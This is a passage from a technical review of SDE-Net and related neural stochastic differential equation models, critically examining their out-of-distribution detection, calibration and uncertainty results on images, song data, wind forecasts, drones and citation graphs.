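The ablation does not test the simple alternative of keeping the outlier-trained g, skipping the noisy steps and using g(x₀) as the score. Kong and colleagues show the noise level by itself only for toy data. On images, they always compute the score from the averaged class probabilities, and there appears to be no published test of g alone.

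There are two reasons to expect g alone to do well. It gives the same value every time, so it avoids the sampling error of a ten-run average. It also need not rise for an ambiguous digit in a familiar style, which lowers the confidence score.

The class probabilities, however, contain information that g lacks. An ordinary ResNet trained on SVHN rejects about two thirds of CIFAR-10 photographs without any outlier training, because many photographs do not strongly resemble any digit. If g gives a low value to a photograph of a frog because its colours resemble those of a house number, the classifier may still divide its probability between 6 and 8, and the low confidence score would then identify the photograph as an outlier. If such cases are common, the noisy predictions will detect more outliers than g does.

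Anyone with a trained SDE-Net could easily run the experiment, since it needs only the AUROC of g(x₀), the class probabilities without noise, and the usual ten-run average. If g(x₀) alone matched the average on SVHN and CIFAR-10, detection would not require the 60 drift evaluations per image, though they would still be needed to lower the class probabilities on unfamiliar images.

### Other sources of artificial outliers

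By default, SDE-Net trains on copies of the training images with added Gaussian noise of variance 4. With MNIST as the familiar dataset, Kong and colleagues replaced these copies with either images of pure Gaussian noise with variance 1 or real house numbers from the SVHN training set. The table gives the share of test outliers rejected at the usual threshold.

| Model and training outliers | SVHN | SEMEION | CIFAR-10 |
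|---|---|---|---|
| SDE-Net, noisy digits | 97.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| SDE-Net, pure noise | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SDE-Net, house numbers | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Prior network, noisy digits | 90.4% | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| Prior network, pure noise | 89.0% | 91.0% | 96.8% |
| Prior network, house numbers | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

For models trained with SVHN house numbers as outliers, the SVHN results are weak evidence of how well they detect unknown inputs, because the training and test outliers come from the same dataset. In the other, more useful results, SDE-Net works with all three kinds of training outlier, while the prior network does clearly better with house numbers than with either kind of noise. Kong and colleagues conclude that the prior network easily overfits to its training outliers and that SDE-Net is more robust.

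The results also partly resolve the concern that training g on noisy images might teach it to recognise only noise and miss photographs of objects. SDE-Net trained on MNIST rejected 99.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs, which Kong and colleagues had converted to greyscale and shrunk to the size of a digit. Pure noise worked at least as well as noisy digits, so the training outliers did not have to lie near the edge of the training data, where Hafner and colleagues had proposed placing them.

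But MNIST is an easy case because its images have a thin bright stroke on a black background, and both noise and photographs fill that background with other values. A diffusion net that learned only to check whether the background is black would reject nearly all of both. SEMEION digits also have a plain background, so g must use some other cue there, perhaps stroke thickness or sharpness. The house numbers in SVHN have no uniform background, so the choice of outliers may matter more there, but Kong and colleagues report this comparison only for MNIST.

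### Houses among songs

For regression, Kong and colleagues trained the models to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features. Their outliers came from the Boston Housing dataset, which describes neighbourhoods by features such as crime rate and number of rooms. Each record has only 13 features, so they repeated these six times and filled the remaining 12 places with zeros. They ranked the inputs by the variance of the predicted mean across runs or across members of the ensemble.

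| Method | AUROC | Outliers rejected | AUPR out | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 59.8% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 8.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.8% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 9.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53.0% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 8.7 |
| p-SGLD | 52.3% | 9.2% | 1.1% | 9.3 |
| SDE-Net | 84.4% | 60.4% | 21.3% | 8.7 |

The prediction error is the root mean square error in years. The AUPR out values are low because there are few outliers. The test set has 51,630 songs and the housing dataset has 506 records, so a random ranking would score about 1% on AUPR out. The baselines are barely better than chance on this measure.

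Kong and colleagues attribute SDE-Net's success to the diffusion net, which learns a direct relationship between an input and its uncertainty. That is a fair explanation of how the model works, but SDE-Net was also the only model in this test that trained on outliers. They left out the prior network because it works only for classification. Noise contrastive priors, from which they took their method for generating outliers, were designed for regression and would have been a natural baseline.

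The outlier records repeat every feature six times, so a simple check for repeated values would catch all of them. SDE-Net still accepted about 40% of these records at a threshold that accepts 95% of songs.

The repetition may even have helped SDE-Net. Suppose all features have variance 1 and the song features are independent. The average of six song features then has variance 1/6, while the average of six copies of one housing feature has variance 1, because copies do not cancel one another. Adding independent noise of variance 4 to each song feature raises the variance of the average to 5/6, so by this measure the padded houses look much like the noisy songs on which g trained. The effect would be weaker in practice because real audio features are correlated, but the layers before g compute weighted sums of features and could pick up the difference in variance.

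The test shows that an outlier-trained diffusion net can flag a gross change in a table's structure that hardly affects the disagreement within an ensemble. A test closer to real use would hold out songs of one genre, or recordings from one period, and check whether the model's predictions for them vary more between runs.

Kong and colleagues also used the song data for active learning. Every model started with 50 labelled songs and acquired 50 more after every 100 epochs, using the acquisition rule that favours high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. SDE-Net's error on the full test set fell steadily as it received more labels. Bayes by Backprop and p-SGLD had barely improved after 100 acquisitions, while the ordinary network and the ensemble improved at first and then got worse. Kong and colleagues think the rule kept selecting uninformative songs for these last two models, which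 overfitted the small training set.

This experiment comes closer than their others to testing whether the variance indicates what the model could still learn. The result is hard to interpret because the models differ both in which songs they select for labeling and in how well they learn from a given set of songs. SDE-Net might have improved just as steadily if the songs had been selected at random. Training every model on the same random selections would separate the two effects, but Kong and colleagues describe no such run.

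### Mistakes and calibration on familiar images

SDE-Net loses its clear lead when the task is to recognise its own mistakes on familiar images. For misclassification detection, the AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Kong and colleagues report these figures:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 94.3% | 90.1% |
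| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 91.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.8% | 90.4% |
| Prior network | 91.8% | 84.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 96.5% | 91.8% |
| p-SGLD | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| SDE-Net | 96.8% | 92.3% |

The ensemble was best on MNIST and p-SGLD on SVHN, with SDE-Net second on both. All the MNIST results are based on few mistakes. With an accuracy of 99.4%, SDE-Net misclassified only about 60 of the 10,000 test digits. Its AUROC varied by 0.9 points between initializations, more than its gap to the ensemble.

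This result is unsurprising given SDE-Net's design. Mistakes on familiar images often come from ambiguity, such as a 4 that looks like a 9. But g trains without class labels and learns to be small on all training images, including the ambiguous ones. The confidence score can therefore detect most mistakes only through the ordinary class probabilities, as in a ResNet. SDE-Net still did about two points better than the ordinary ResNet on both datasets. Training with some noise may have made its probabilities more informative, but the ablation does not include this task.

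SDE-Net came first on one measure, AUPR with errors as the positive class. It scored 53.9% on SVHN, compared with 50.7% for Bayes by Backprop and 46.5% for the ensemble. However, this measure rises with the share of errors, and SDE-Net made more errors than the ensemble. A random ranking would score 5.8% for SDE-Net and 4.6% for the ensemble, so their baselines differ.

Kong and colleagues accept that p-SGLD is the best method overall for this task, but they recommend SDE-Net in practice because p-SGLD needs extra storage and an ensemble needs extra training. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* evaluates misclassification and OOD detection together, and deep ensembles had the best overall score on its CIFAR tests. Methods built only for OOD detection, such as ODIN and ReAct, did worse than the plain confidence score. A lead in OOD detection alone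 is therefore weak evidence that a method will also detect a model's errors.

On MNIST, SDE-Net's expected calibration error was about as low as that of the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. On SVHN, its calibration error was lower than that of every baseline, even though it was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet. One likely reason for the better calibration is that averaging over noisy runs tends to reduce overconfidence.

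### Reruns with missing data

Wang and Yao (2021) retested SDE-Net while extending it to handle incomplete data in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations with Neural Processes Family Members for Uncertainty Estimation*. They added a neural process, a network that predicts unknown values from a set of known ones. It fills in missing pixels in images before SDE-Net classifies them, and it replaces SDE-Net's first and last layers for tabular data.

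In Wang and Yao's rerun of the song test, SDE-Net had an AUROC of 84.1%, close to the 84.4% in the paper by Kong and colleagues, and the same prediction error of 8.7 years. Wang and Yao trained g with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a two-class classifier, instead of the difference between its average outputs on clean and noisy inputs. The similar results suggest that the choice between these losses matters little here. The rerun is weaker evidence about the baselines, because its AUROCs for Bayes by Backprop and dropout match the original ones to the last digit, including the standard deviations, and may not come from new runs.

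One of the extensions shows that g can detect outliers poorly even when the features it receives are good enough for prediction. With one type of neural process around SDE-Net, the prediction error was almost unchanged at 8.9 years, but the AUROC fell to 59.3%, about the level of the ensemble. With another type, which uses attention to weigh the known values, the AUROC was 84.2%, practically the same as SDE-Net's, and the AUPR out was higher, at 28.8% compared with 24.7%. That model has 288,500 parameters, 23 times as many as SDE-Net.

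For images, Wang and Yao deleted a random share of the pixels in each MNIST test digit and asked the models to tell the damaged digits from house numbers:

| Missing pixels | SDE-Net: accuracy | SDE-Net: AUROC | With completion: accuracy | With completion: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 80.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 49.3% | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
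| 90% | 14.6% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 96.2% |

With 10% of the pixels missing, SDE-Net did about as well as in the original test on complete digits, where its AUROC was 99.5%. Filling in the missing pixels helped a lot when at least half were missing.

The table also shows that a high AUROC can give a user little protection against wrong predictions. With 70% of the pixels missing, SDE-Net misclassified half of the digits, yet it usually assigned digits higher confidence than house numbers. Wang and Yao count every damaged digit as in-distribution, so accepting a digit raises the AUROC even when the model misclassifies it. With 90% missing, the model with completion misclassified almost two thirds of the digits and still had an AUROC of 96.2%. It would often be better to reject images this badly damaged.

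Wang and Yao repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the source of outliers. With only 10% of the pixels missing, SDE-Net classified 23% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and had an AUROC of 37.8%, well below chance. Completion raised the accuracy to 79% and the AUROC to 60.0%, but at the usual threshold the model with completion rejected only 4.5% of the SVHN images, slightly fewer than the 5% that random guessing would reject.

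Ordinary methods can do far better on this pair when the images are complete. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a much larger network had an AUROC of 93.9% with the plain confidence score, and an ensemble of such networks reached 96.0%. Wang and Yao do not report the test without missing pixels, so this gap does not show that SDE-Net cannot handle CIFAR-10.

The deleted pixels probably explain much of the failure. Most of an MNIST image is black, so deleting pixels often changes nothing, but in a colour photograph every deleted pixel leaves a speck. Wang and Yao deleted pixels from the familiar photographs and left the house numbers intact. A dropout network, which never trained on outliers, also had an AUROC of only 50.9%. SDE-Net may have done worse because g learns to treat noisy images as outliers, and a photograph full of specks resembles a noisy image. This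 explanation is incomplete, since SDE-Net's AUROC rose to about 50% when more pixels were missing instead of falling further.

Bayes by Backprop had an AUROC of 92.6% in the same test but classified only 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, which would make it of little use to most people. Wang and Yao take this AUROC as a sign that it is better at recognising SVHN as unfamiliar, but its AUROC was only 87.8% on the easier MNIST images, where SDE-Net reached 99.9%.

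### A comparison with other outlier-trained methods

No one appears to have published an AUROC for SDE-Net with complete CIFAR-10 images as the familiar data, or to have rerun the method on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used for large-scale tests. The closest substitute is a comparison by Shen and colleagues, who used the same setup, with an 18-layer ResNet, to test SDE-Net and other methods that train on outliers.

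They argue that uncertainty should rise gradually. A house number is unfamiliar to a model trained on MNIST, but the model may still read it correctly, so its uncertainty should be between that for a handwritten digit and that for an animal photograph. To test this, they took 9,000 images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, sorted them into three clusters by uncertainty alone, and counted how many images were in the cluster for their own dataset.

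SDE-Net put 67.7% of the images in the right cluster, close to the 68.1% of Shen and colleagues' own model. WOODS, another method that trains with outliers, reached 65.5%, and outlier exposure reached 42.2%. Nearly all of SDE-Net's errors were on house numbers, which are legible digits in a new style. It grouped 89% of the house numbers with the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show subjects such as frogs.

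If the only aim is to separate MNIST from everything else, the same counts favour SDE-Net:

| Method | House numbers separated from MNIST | Photographs separated from MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SDE-Net | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| WOODS | 86.9% | 96.2% |
| Shen and colleagues' model | 34.5% | 86.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0% | 54.4% |

No method put any MNIST digit in the wrong cluster. However, the borders between clusters depend on how each method's uncertainty values are spread, so a method that did poorly here might still separate the datasets well with a suitable threshold. Reporting AUROC would have avoided this problem.

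A second test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three groups of 100 images. SDE-Net put 78.7% of them in the right cluster, behind outlier exposure at 84.0%, Shen and colleagues' model at 86.3% and WOODS at 98.7%. SDE-Net again mostly confused the two unfamiliar groups with each other. It placed 3 of the 200 unfamiliar images with the familiar ones, compared with 4 for WOODS and 10 for outlier exposure. With so few images, these counts are too close to rank the methods as detectors, but SDE-Net showed no sign of failing on complete natural photographs as it did on damaged ones.

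## Tests on time series, physical systems and graphs

In an image classifier, the state of the stochastic differential equation is a list of internal features, and time stands for depth in the network. In a model of the weather or a drone, the state can be the wind speed or the drone's velocity, and time is measured in days or seconds. The noise then describes how far the real system may stray from the prediction, and we can compare this with what happened next. For graphs, such as research papers linked by citations, the state is internal, as it is for images, but each node's state also depends on its neighbours.

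Delay-SDE-net, by Eggen and Midtfjord, forecasts time series. Djeumou and colleagues model springs, pendulums and drones with noise that grows with distance from the training data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Stochastic Diffusion for Estimating Uncertainty in Node Classification*, present GNSD, which classifies the nodes of a graph. The three models differ in what stops training from shrinking the noise to zero and in whether they train on outliers:

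| Model | What keeps the noise from vanishing | Outliers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-SDE-net | One noise network must match past prediction errors, and another must separate familiar inputs from outliers | Yes, artificial ones |
| Distance-aware model | Loss terms that make the noise rise away from the data | No, but it samples points around the data |
| GNSD | Nothing in the loss | No |

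### Two kinds of noise in a forecast

Delay-SDE-net predicts the next value of a series from the last p values:

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(t, x(t), …, x(t−p+1)) Δt + (g_a + g_e) ΔW

SDE-Net uses only x(t), so it cannot distinguish a rising wind from a falling one. If the wind blows at 20 m/s today, it matters whether it blew at 10 or 30 m/s yesterday.

Eggen and Midtfjord train the three networks in sequence. The drift f first learns to predict the series without noise. The aleatoric network g_a then learns to match the squared errors e² of the trained drift, so that g_a²Δt ≈ e². If f typically misses by 2 m/s at a certain time of year, the ideal g_a then is 2 for a one-day step. This order prevents diffusion collapse, because f is already fixed when g_a starts training and its errors give g_a a target above zero. The epistemic network g_e trains last and learns to separate training inputs from artificial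 outliers, much as in SDE-Net.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are only approximate. A better network could avoid some of f's errors, but g_a does not separate these from true randomness, as Eggen and Midtfjord acknowledge. Also, g_a and g_e multiply the same Brownian motion, so their standard deviations add, and the total variance is not the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic variance. With g_a = 3 and g_e = 4, the variance over one day is (3 + 4)² = 49, whereas independent sources of noise would give 3² + 4² = 25.

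The design is fast because the networks output the standard deviation of a one-step forecast directly, without repeated runs of the model.

### Outliers by soft Brownian offset

Delay-SDE-net generates its artificial outliers with soft Brownian offset, the random walk that starts at a training point and stops only when it is at least a set distance from all the training data.

Suppose the training values fill the range from −10 to 10 and the minimum distance is 3. A walk that starts at 8 might move to 9.4, 11.8 and 13.5, where it stops because the nearest training value is 3.5 away. SDE-Net adds noise only once, so it would have labelled 9.4 an outlier. If the steps are small, most of the outliers land just beyond the minimum distance, near the boundary of the data, where Hafner and colleagues wanted to place theirs.

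Eggen and Midtfjord generate two types of outliers. In the first, they add separate noise to each of the last p values, which creates abnormal jumps from day to day. In the second, a value is abnormal for its time of year. Eggen and Midtfjord advise users to tailor the outliers to the rare events that matter in their application. This is sensible, but users must then already have some idea of what an unfamiliar event will look like.

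### Simulated series and stratospheric wind

Eggen and Midtfjord first tested the model on 110 simulated years of daily values from a two-dimensional system with a memory of four days. They trained on 90 years, tuned on ten and tested on ten. The baselines were SDE-Net and a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that also uses past values. They created OOD data by running the same system with 2.5 times the noise, then pasted ten short stretches of it into the test series. These stretches made up 3.9% of the test series.

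The second test used daily measurements of the east-west wind in the stratosphere at 60° north, with temperature as an additional input. The models trained on data from 1979 to 2008 and forecast 2009 to 2018. In the table, "error" is the root mean square error, and wind speeds are in m/s.

| Measure | VAR | SDE-Net | Delay-SDE-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: prediction error, 1 day ahead | 0.70 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
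| Simulation: error of the aleatoric variance, 1 day | 0.58 | 3.03 | 0.26 |
| Simulation: AUROC for outliers | – | 90.1% | 99.2% |
| Wind: prediction error, 1 day ahead | 2.31 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| Wind: prediction error, 7 days ahead | 6.82 | 7.93 | 6.73 |
| Wind: error of the total variance, 1 day | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Wind: error of the total variance, 7 days | 148 | 179 | 130 |

Eggen and Midtfjord simulated data from an equation they wrote themselves, so they could compare each estimate of aleatoric variance with the correct value. Delay-SDE-net's estimates were much closer than SDE-Net's. This is unusually direct evidence, because image datasets don't include a true value for the randomness in a label.

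The AUROC figures are computed from the output of the outlier-trained noise network alone, a test that Kong and colleagues did not report for images. SDE-Net reaches 90.1% here without any noisy runs, so a noise network can be a fairly good detector by itself, at least on this simple series.

However, the outliers were probably easy to detect. Eggen and Midtfjord chose the stretches so that their values would lie outside the training range, although the published condition has its inequality signs reversed. If every pasted value met the intended condition, flagging any value outside the training range would detect them all. The test outliers also resemble the outliers used to train g_e, because multiplying the noise by 2.5 produces the same kind of abnormal jump as soft Brownian offset.

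It is also unclear why Delay-SDE-net detects more outliers than SDE-Net, because the models differ in both their artificial outliers and the number of past values they receive. An abnormal jump is hard to recognise from a single day's value, so the extra days might explain the whole gain. Training SDE-Net with soft Brownian offset, or Delay-SDE-net with simple Gaussian outliers, would separate the two effects, but Eggen and Midtfjord did neither.

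The linear VAR, which also uses past values, predicted the wind better than SDE-Net at every range from two to seven days. Eggen and Midtfjord conclude that, on these data, including past values matters more than using nonlinear functions.

On the wind data, Delay-SDE-net's lead over SDE-Net in estimating its own uncertainty nearly disappears once forecast accuracy is taken into account. The measure compares the predicted variance with the squared error of each forecast, and both are smaller when a model predicts well. Dividing the error of the variance by the mean squared prediction error corrects for this. The result is 2.8 for the VAR, 2.8 for SDE-Net and 2.7 for Delay-SDE-net at one day ahead, and 3.2, 2.8 and 2.9 at seven days.

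The wind data contain rare natural events called sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the strong westerly winter wind slows down and may reverse. In the plots for 2012, g_e rises around two minor warmings and at the start of a major one, while g_a underestimates the errors there. This is encouraging, but Eggen and Midtfjord scaled up g_e in these plots for illustration and report no AUROC for warmings. Warmings occur about six times a decade, so the model's 30 years of training data probably include around 18 of them.

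### Noise that grows with distance

Djeumou and colleagues build the rise in noise into the loss instead of training on labelled outliers. Their equation is

dx = f(x, u) dt + σ_max ⊙ h(η(x, u)) dW

Here u is the control input, such as the commands to a drone's motors, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function h turns the unfamiliarity score η, between 0 and 1, into a noise level for each coordinate, up to the cap σ_max. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms, in which z_i is a training point made up of a state and a control input:

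| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | average of ‖simulated state − observed state‖² | Keeps predictions close to the observed paths |
| Gradient | Σ ‖∇η(z_i)‖ | Makes η flat at each training point |
| Convexity | Σ (shortfall)² | Makes η curve upwards around each training point |
| Steepness | Σ 1/μ_i | Makes the upward curve steep |

The shortfall is the amount by which η violates the following inequality, for pairs of points z and z′ drawn at random around z_i:

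η(z′) ≥ η(z) + ∇η(z)·(z′ − z) + μ_i ‖z′ − z‖²

The first two terms on the right describe the tangent to η at z, so η has to rise above its tangent at least as fast as a parabola of steepness μ_i. For example, if η is zero and flat at a training point and μ_i = 100, it has to be at least 0.25 at a distance of 0.05 and at least 1 at a distance of 0.1. The fourth term rewards large values of μ_i, so it makes η approach its maximum a short distance from the data.

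The randomly drawn points serve a similar purpose to SDE-Net's noisy copies, since both methods use training to raise the noise around the data. But SDE-Net's loss treats all noisy copies as equally out-of-distribution, whereas this loss trains the noise to rise more at points farther from the data.

According to Djeumou and colleagues, the noise near the training data can capture the system's own randomness. But the data term is a squared error, which always falls when the simulated states scatter less, even if the real system is random. The noise near the data is therefore likely to be smaller than the real randomness, unlike in Delay-SDE-net, where g_a has to match the size of the errors. Djeumou and colleagues suggest replacing this term in future work with one that captures aleatoric uncertainty better.

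### A spring and an ensemble

The simplest physical test is a mass on a damped spring. Djeumou and colleagues simulated five noisy trajectories of five seconds each, all starting in one corner of the state space. The fact that velocity is the rate of change of position was built into the model, but it had to learn the acceleration. The baselines were a neural ODE with the same structure and an ensemble of five networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution. Each model predicted 100 trajectories over 0.2 seconds from every point on a grid of starting states.

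Near the training data, the ensemble's errors were at least ten times those of the neural SDE. The neural SDE's variance was low near the data and high elsewhere, while the ensemble's variance had no clear relation to the data. In a second experiment with more varied training data, the ensemble's predictions diverged within 0.3 seconds, while the neural SDE gave usable predictions for eight seconds when started outside the training region.

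The neural SDE had some physics built in and the ensemble did not, so the noise alone doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between them. The neural ODE, which had the same physics but no noise, was also accurate. The ensemble's poor accuracy is therefore not evidence for using noise, although the comparison of variances is still informative.

The variance maps show that the noise appears in the right places, as the loss was designed to achieve, but they don't show whether its size is right. Outside the training data, the neural SDE's variance was high but its accuracy fell only slightly, because the learned drift extrapolated well. Distance from the data was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error on this system. This result fits Djeumou and colleagues' description of the noise as a conservative estimate of uncertainty.

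The same noise might be too small for other systems. The cap on the velocity noise was 0.02, so after 0.2 seconds it could add a standard deviation of at most about 0.02 × √0.2 ≈ 0.009, ignoring the effect of the drift. That is slightly less than the measurement noise of 0.01. If the drift had been badly wrong far from the data, the predicted uncertainty would have been too small, because the user sets the cap in advance.

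### Learning to control from recorded data

A better test of an uncertainty estimate is whether it improves decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a control policy from recorded data without further access to the real system. One approach is to train a simulator on the data and then train the policy in the simulator. This risks model exploitation, in which the policy earns high rewards by steering into states where the simulator is wrong. Strong noise in unfamiliar states makes these rewards unreliable, so the policy has less to gain from entering those states.

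Djeumou and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart with a hinged pole that the policy has to swing upright. They used two datasets of 20,000 steps each, one from random actions and one from a policy already trained on the true system for 600,000 steps. With the random data, the policy trained in the neural SDE performed about as well as the one trained on the true system, using a thirtieth of the data. With the second dataset, which covers fewer states, it did worse until they built more physics into the model. The policy trained in the ensemble got far more reward in its simulator than on the true system, a sign of model exploitation. The policy trained in the neural SDE showed much less of this.

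The comparison with the neural ODE isolates the effect of the noise better than any of the image tests. When both models were built so that the control force enters the equations linearly, they predicted equally well, inside and outside the training data alike, but the policy trained in the neural SDE earned higher rewards. The two models had the same architecture apart from the diffusion term, so the noise is the likely reason. It is still unclear whether the noise has to grow with distance from the training data. Constant noise can also make a policy more cautious, so a simulator with constant noise would have been a useful further baseline.

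The extra computation was modest. Training took four and a half minutes for the neural SDE and about two minutes for the neural ODE. Simulating 50 noisy paths of 100 steps with the neural SDE took 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for a single path of the neural ODE.

### A drone with three minutes of data

The most demanding test used a real hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. A person flew it by remote control for 203 seconds in total. The drift used the standard equations for a rigid body, and the model learned the rest, such as the thrust from each motor and air resistance. A controller then used the model to plan ahead, updating its plan with each new estimate of the drone's position and speed.

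The drone followed a figure-eight course with a root mean square error of 15 cm. It reached 3.6 m/s and tilted by up to 32°, compared with maximums of 2.7 m/s and 23° in the training data. These values are 1.3 to 1.4 times the training maximums, although Djeumou and colleagues describe them as nearly double. Their description fits better as a comparison with typical training data, 95% of which was below 1.71 m/s.

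This result is impressive for three minutes of data, but it is mainly evidence about the drift. The drone flew accurately in states that the model had never seen, which is possible because the laws of motion also hold at higher speeds. If η worked as intended, the noise was high during the fastest parts of the flight, even though the predictions were still good enough for control. The flight does not test whether high noise indicates bad predictions. Testing that would require a flight in which the drift fails, for example with a damaged rotor or in a strong wind.

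### Why a node depends on its neighbours

In a citation graph, each paper is a node and each citation is a link, and a classifier predicts each paper's topic. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so a graph neural network combines the words of each paper with information from its neighbours. For example, a paper that mentions "cells" is probably about batteries rather than biology if it cites chemists.

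This makes it harder to say which nodes are unfamiliar. A paper with ordinary words can have strange neighbours, and an odd paper can have ordinary ones. The drift of GNSD shows how the two mix:

dH = (A(H) − I) H dt + noise

H holds the states of all the nodes, and A(H) contains learned weights that sum to one over the neighbours of each node. The drift therefore pulls each node towards a weighted average of its neighbours. Lin and colleagues use ten steps of length 0.1 on all five of their datasets, so the drift moves a node a tenth of the way towards this average at each step. Suppose there is no noise, and an unfamiliar node starts at 10 while its familiar neighbours stay at 0. After ten steps the node has fallen to 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5. A familiar node that starts at 0 among neighbours fixed at 10 ends at 6.5. A detector that uses only the final states may therefore miss the unfamiliar node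 and flag the familiar one.

GNSD also makes the noise depend on the links. Lin and colleagues want connected nodes to have similar uncertainty, so they define a form of Brownian motion whose covariance is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected. Its entries for linked nodes are negative, which makes their noise negatively correlated. For example, two nodes joined only to each other receive noise of equal size, as intended, but opposite sign. Before this noise enters the state, a second network scales it according to the current node states.

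GNSD's training loss is the expected cross-entropy over noisy runs. It uses no outliers and has no term that keeps the noise above zero, so diffusion collapse is a risk on the labelled nodes. GNSD's scaling network ends in a ReLU, which can output exactly zero. Among other graph models, LGNSDE rules out this collapse by fixing the diffusion in advance, and HyperNSD does so by making each node's noise weights sum to one.

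In practice, GNSD's noise cannot have vanished everywhere. Lin and colleagues detect OOD nodes by the variance of the final states, and the AUROC would be 50% if every variance were zero. Some noise may remain because unlabelled nodes have no loss of their own, so training does not directly reduce their noise. But the loss does not guarantee more noise on unfamiliar nodes than on familiar ones.

### Left-out topics and scrambled features

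Lin and colleagues created OOD nodes in two ways. In label leave-out, they treated some classes as familiar and the nodes of all other classes as outliers. On Pubmed, a graph of medical papers sorted into three topics, they treated one topic as unfamiliar. In feature perturbation, they kept the links but blended the node features with random numbers.

They compared GNSD with twelve other methods. GNNsafe computes the energy score from a classifier's raw outputs and then spreads it along the graph's links. The ensemble has ten graph networks. GRAND is a useful control because it has the same kind of drift as GNSD but no noise. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

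| Dataset and outliers | GRAND | Ensemble | GNNsafe | GNSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers, left-out classes | 80.3% | 79.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Cora, left-out classes | 88.6% | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| CiteSeer, left-out classes | 78.0% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Pubmed, left-out classes | 74.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| OGBN-Arxiv, left-out classes | 70.1% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% |
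| Amazon-Computers, perturbed features | 84.9% | 77.7% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Cora, perturbed features | 87.0% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| CiteSeer, perturbed features | 82.6% | 84.8% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| Pubmed, perturbed features | 80.1% | 82.9% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| OGBN-Arxiv, perturbed features | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

GNSD has the highest AUROC in every row. On left-out classes, it leads GNNsafe by between 0.8 points (on CiteSeer) and 9.1 points (on OGBN-Arxiv), and it leads the ensemble by 1.9 to 14.5 points. The comparison with GNNsafe is fairer than most in the SDE-Net paper, because Lin and colleagues chose the version of GNNsafe that, like GNSD, trains without outliers.

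On graphs, a noisy model can outperform ordinary networks without training on outliers, whereas SDE-Net lost its advantage in the ablation that removed outlier training. Adding noise to GRAND raises the AUROC by 4 to 14 points on left-out classes, which suggests that the noise contributes. But Lin and colleagues score GRAND by the entropy of its predictions and GNSD by the variance of its states, so the choice of score may explain part of the difference.

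The smaller margins are also uncertain, because the tables contain no measure of variation between runs. Lin and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, dropout and step size for GNSD on each dataset, but for the baselines they mention only that the hidden size and number of training epochs matched GNSD's. A lead of less than one point on CiteSeer could come from tuning or chance.

Other methods did better than GNSD on some measures. On OGBN-Arxiv with left-out classes, GNSD accepted 71.6% of the outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar nodes. The ensemble accepted 70.2%, and GPN, a Bayesian method that estimates how densely the training data cover each region, accepted 69.0%. None of these detectors would suit a user who needs to keep nearly all familiar papers and still reject most outliers. On Pubmed, GNNsafe had a slightly higher AUPR than GNSD with familiar nodes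 as the positive class (39.6% compared with 38.7%).

Lin and colleagues tested variants of GNSD with fixed drift weights, a more accurate solver, or exact rather than approximate sampling of the graph noise. The changes had little effect on AUROC, usually less than two points, and on CiteSeer the version with fixed weights did slightly better than the standard model. Exact sampling ran out of memory on OGBN-Arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes. All of the variants keep the noise, so these tests do not show how much it contributes.

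GNSD had the highest AUROC for misclassification detection on all five datasets, although its lead on OGBN-Arxiv was less than 0.1 points. It detects misclassifications using its aleatoric estimate, the average entropy of single runs, instead of the variance of the states. Kong and colleagues used the averaged class probabilities for both tasks, so GNSD's results are a better test of whether it helps to use a different estimate for each task.

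### Stronger evidence than images?

Measured states allow a stricter test than images do, because one can count how often the real outcome falls inside the model's 95% interval, separately for familiar and unfamiliar states. If this coverage is near 95% in both groups, the noise has roughly the right size as well as the right ranking. Jahanshahi and Zhu counted coverage for their oscillators but did not test unfamiliar states separately. Eggen and Midtfjord plotted 95% intervals for the wind in 2012 but did not report how many observations fell inside them.

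Euclidean distance is a more plausible measure of unfamiliarity for a drone than for an image, but it depends on the units. The hexacopter's η takes velocity and rotation rate as inputs, and expressing velocity in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would make the same change in speed count 100 times as much. An engineer can choose sensible scales for these six numbers, but choosing them for the hundreds of word features that describe a paper is much harder.

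The evidence about detection is weaker because most of the outliers with a reported AUROC are artificial. Eggen and Midtfjord made outliers by multiplying the noise in their own simulator, and Lin and colleagues by blending features with random numbers. The left-out topics are more realistic, and GNSD's margins on them are often smaller. The cart-and-pole experiment measures the reward on the true system, so it gives better evidence than the image tests do that noise is useful for controlling physical systems.

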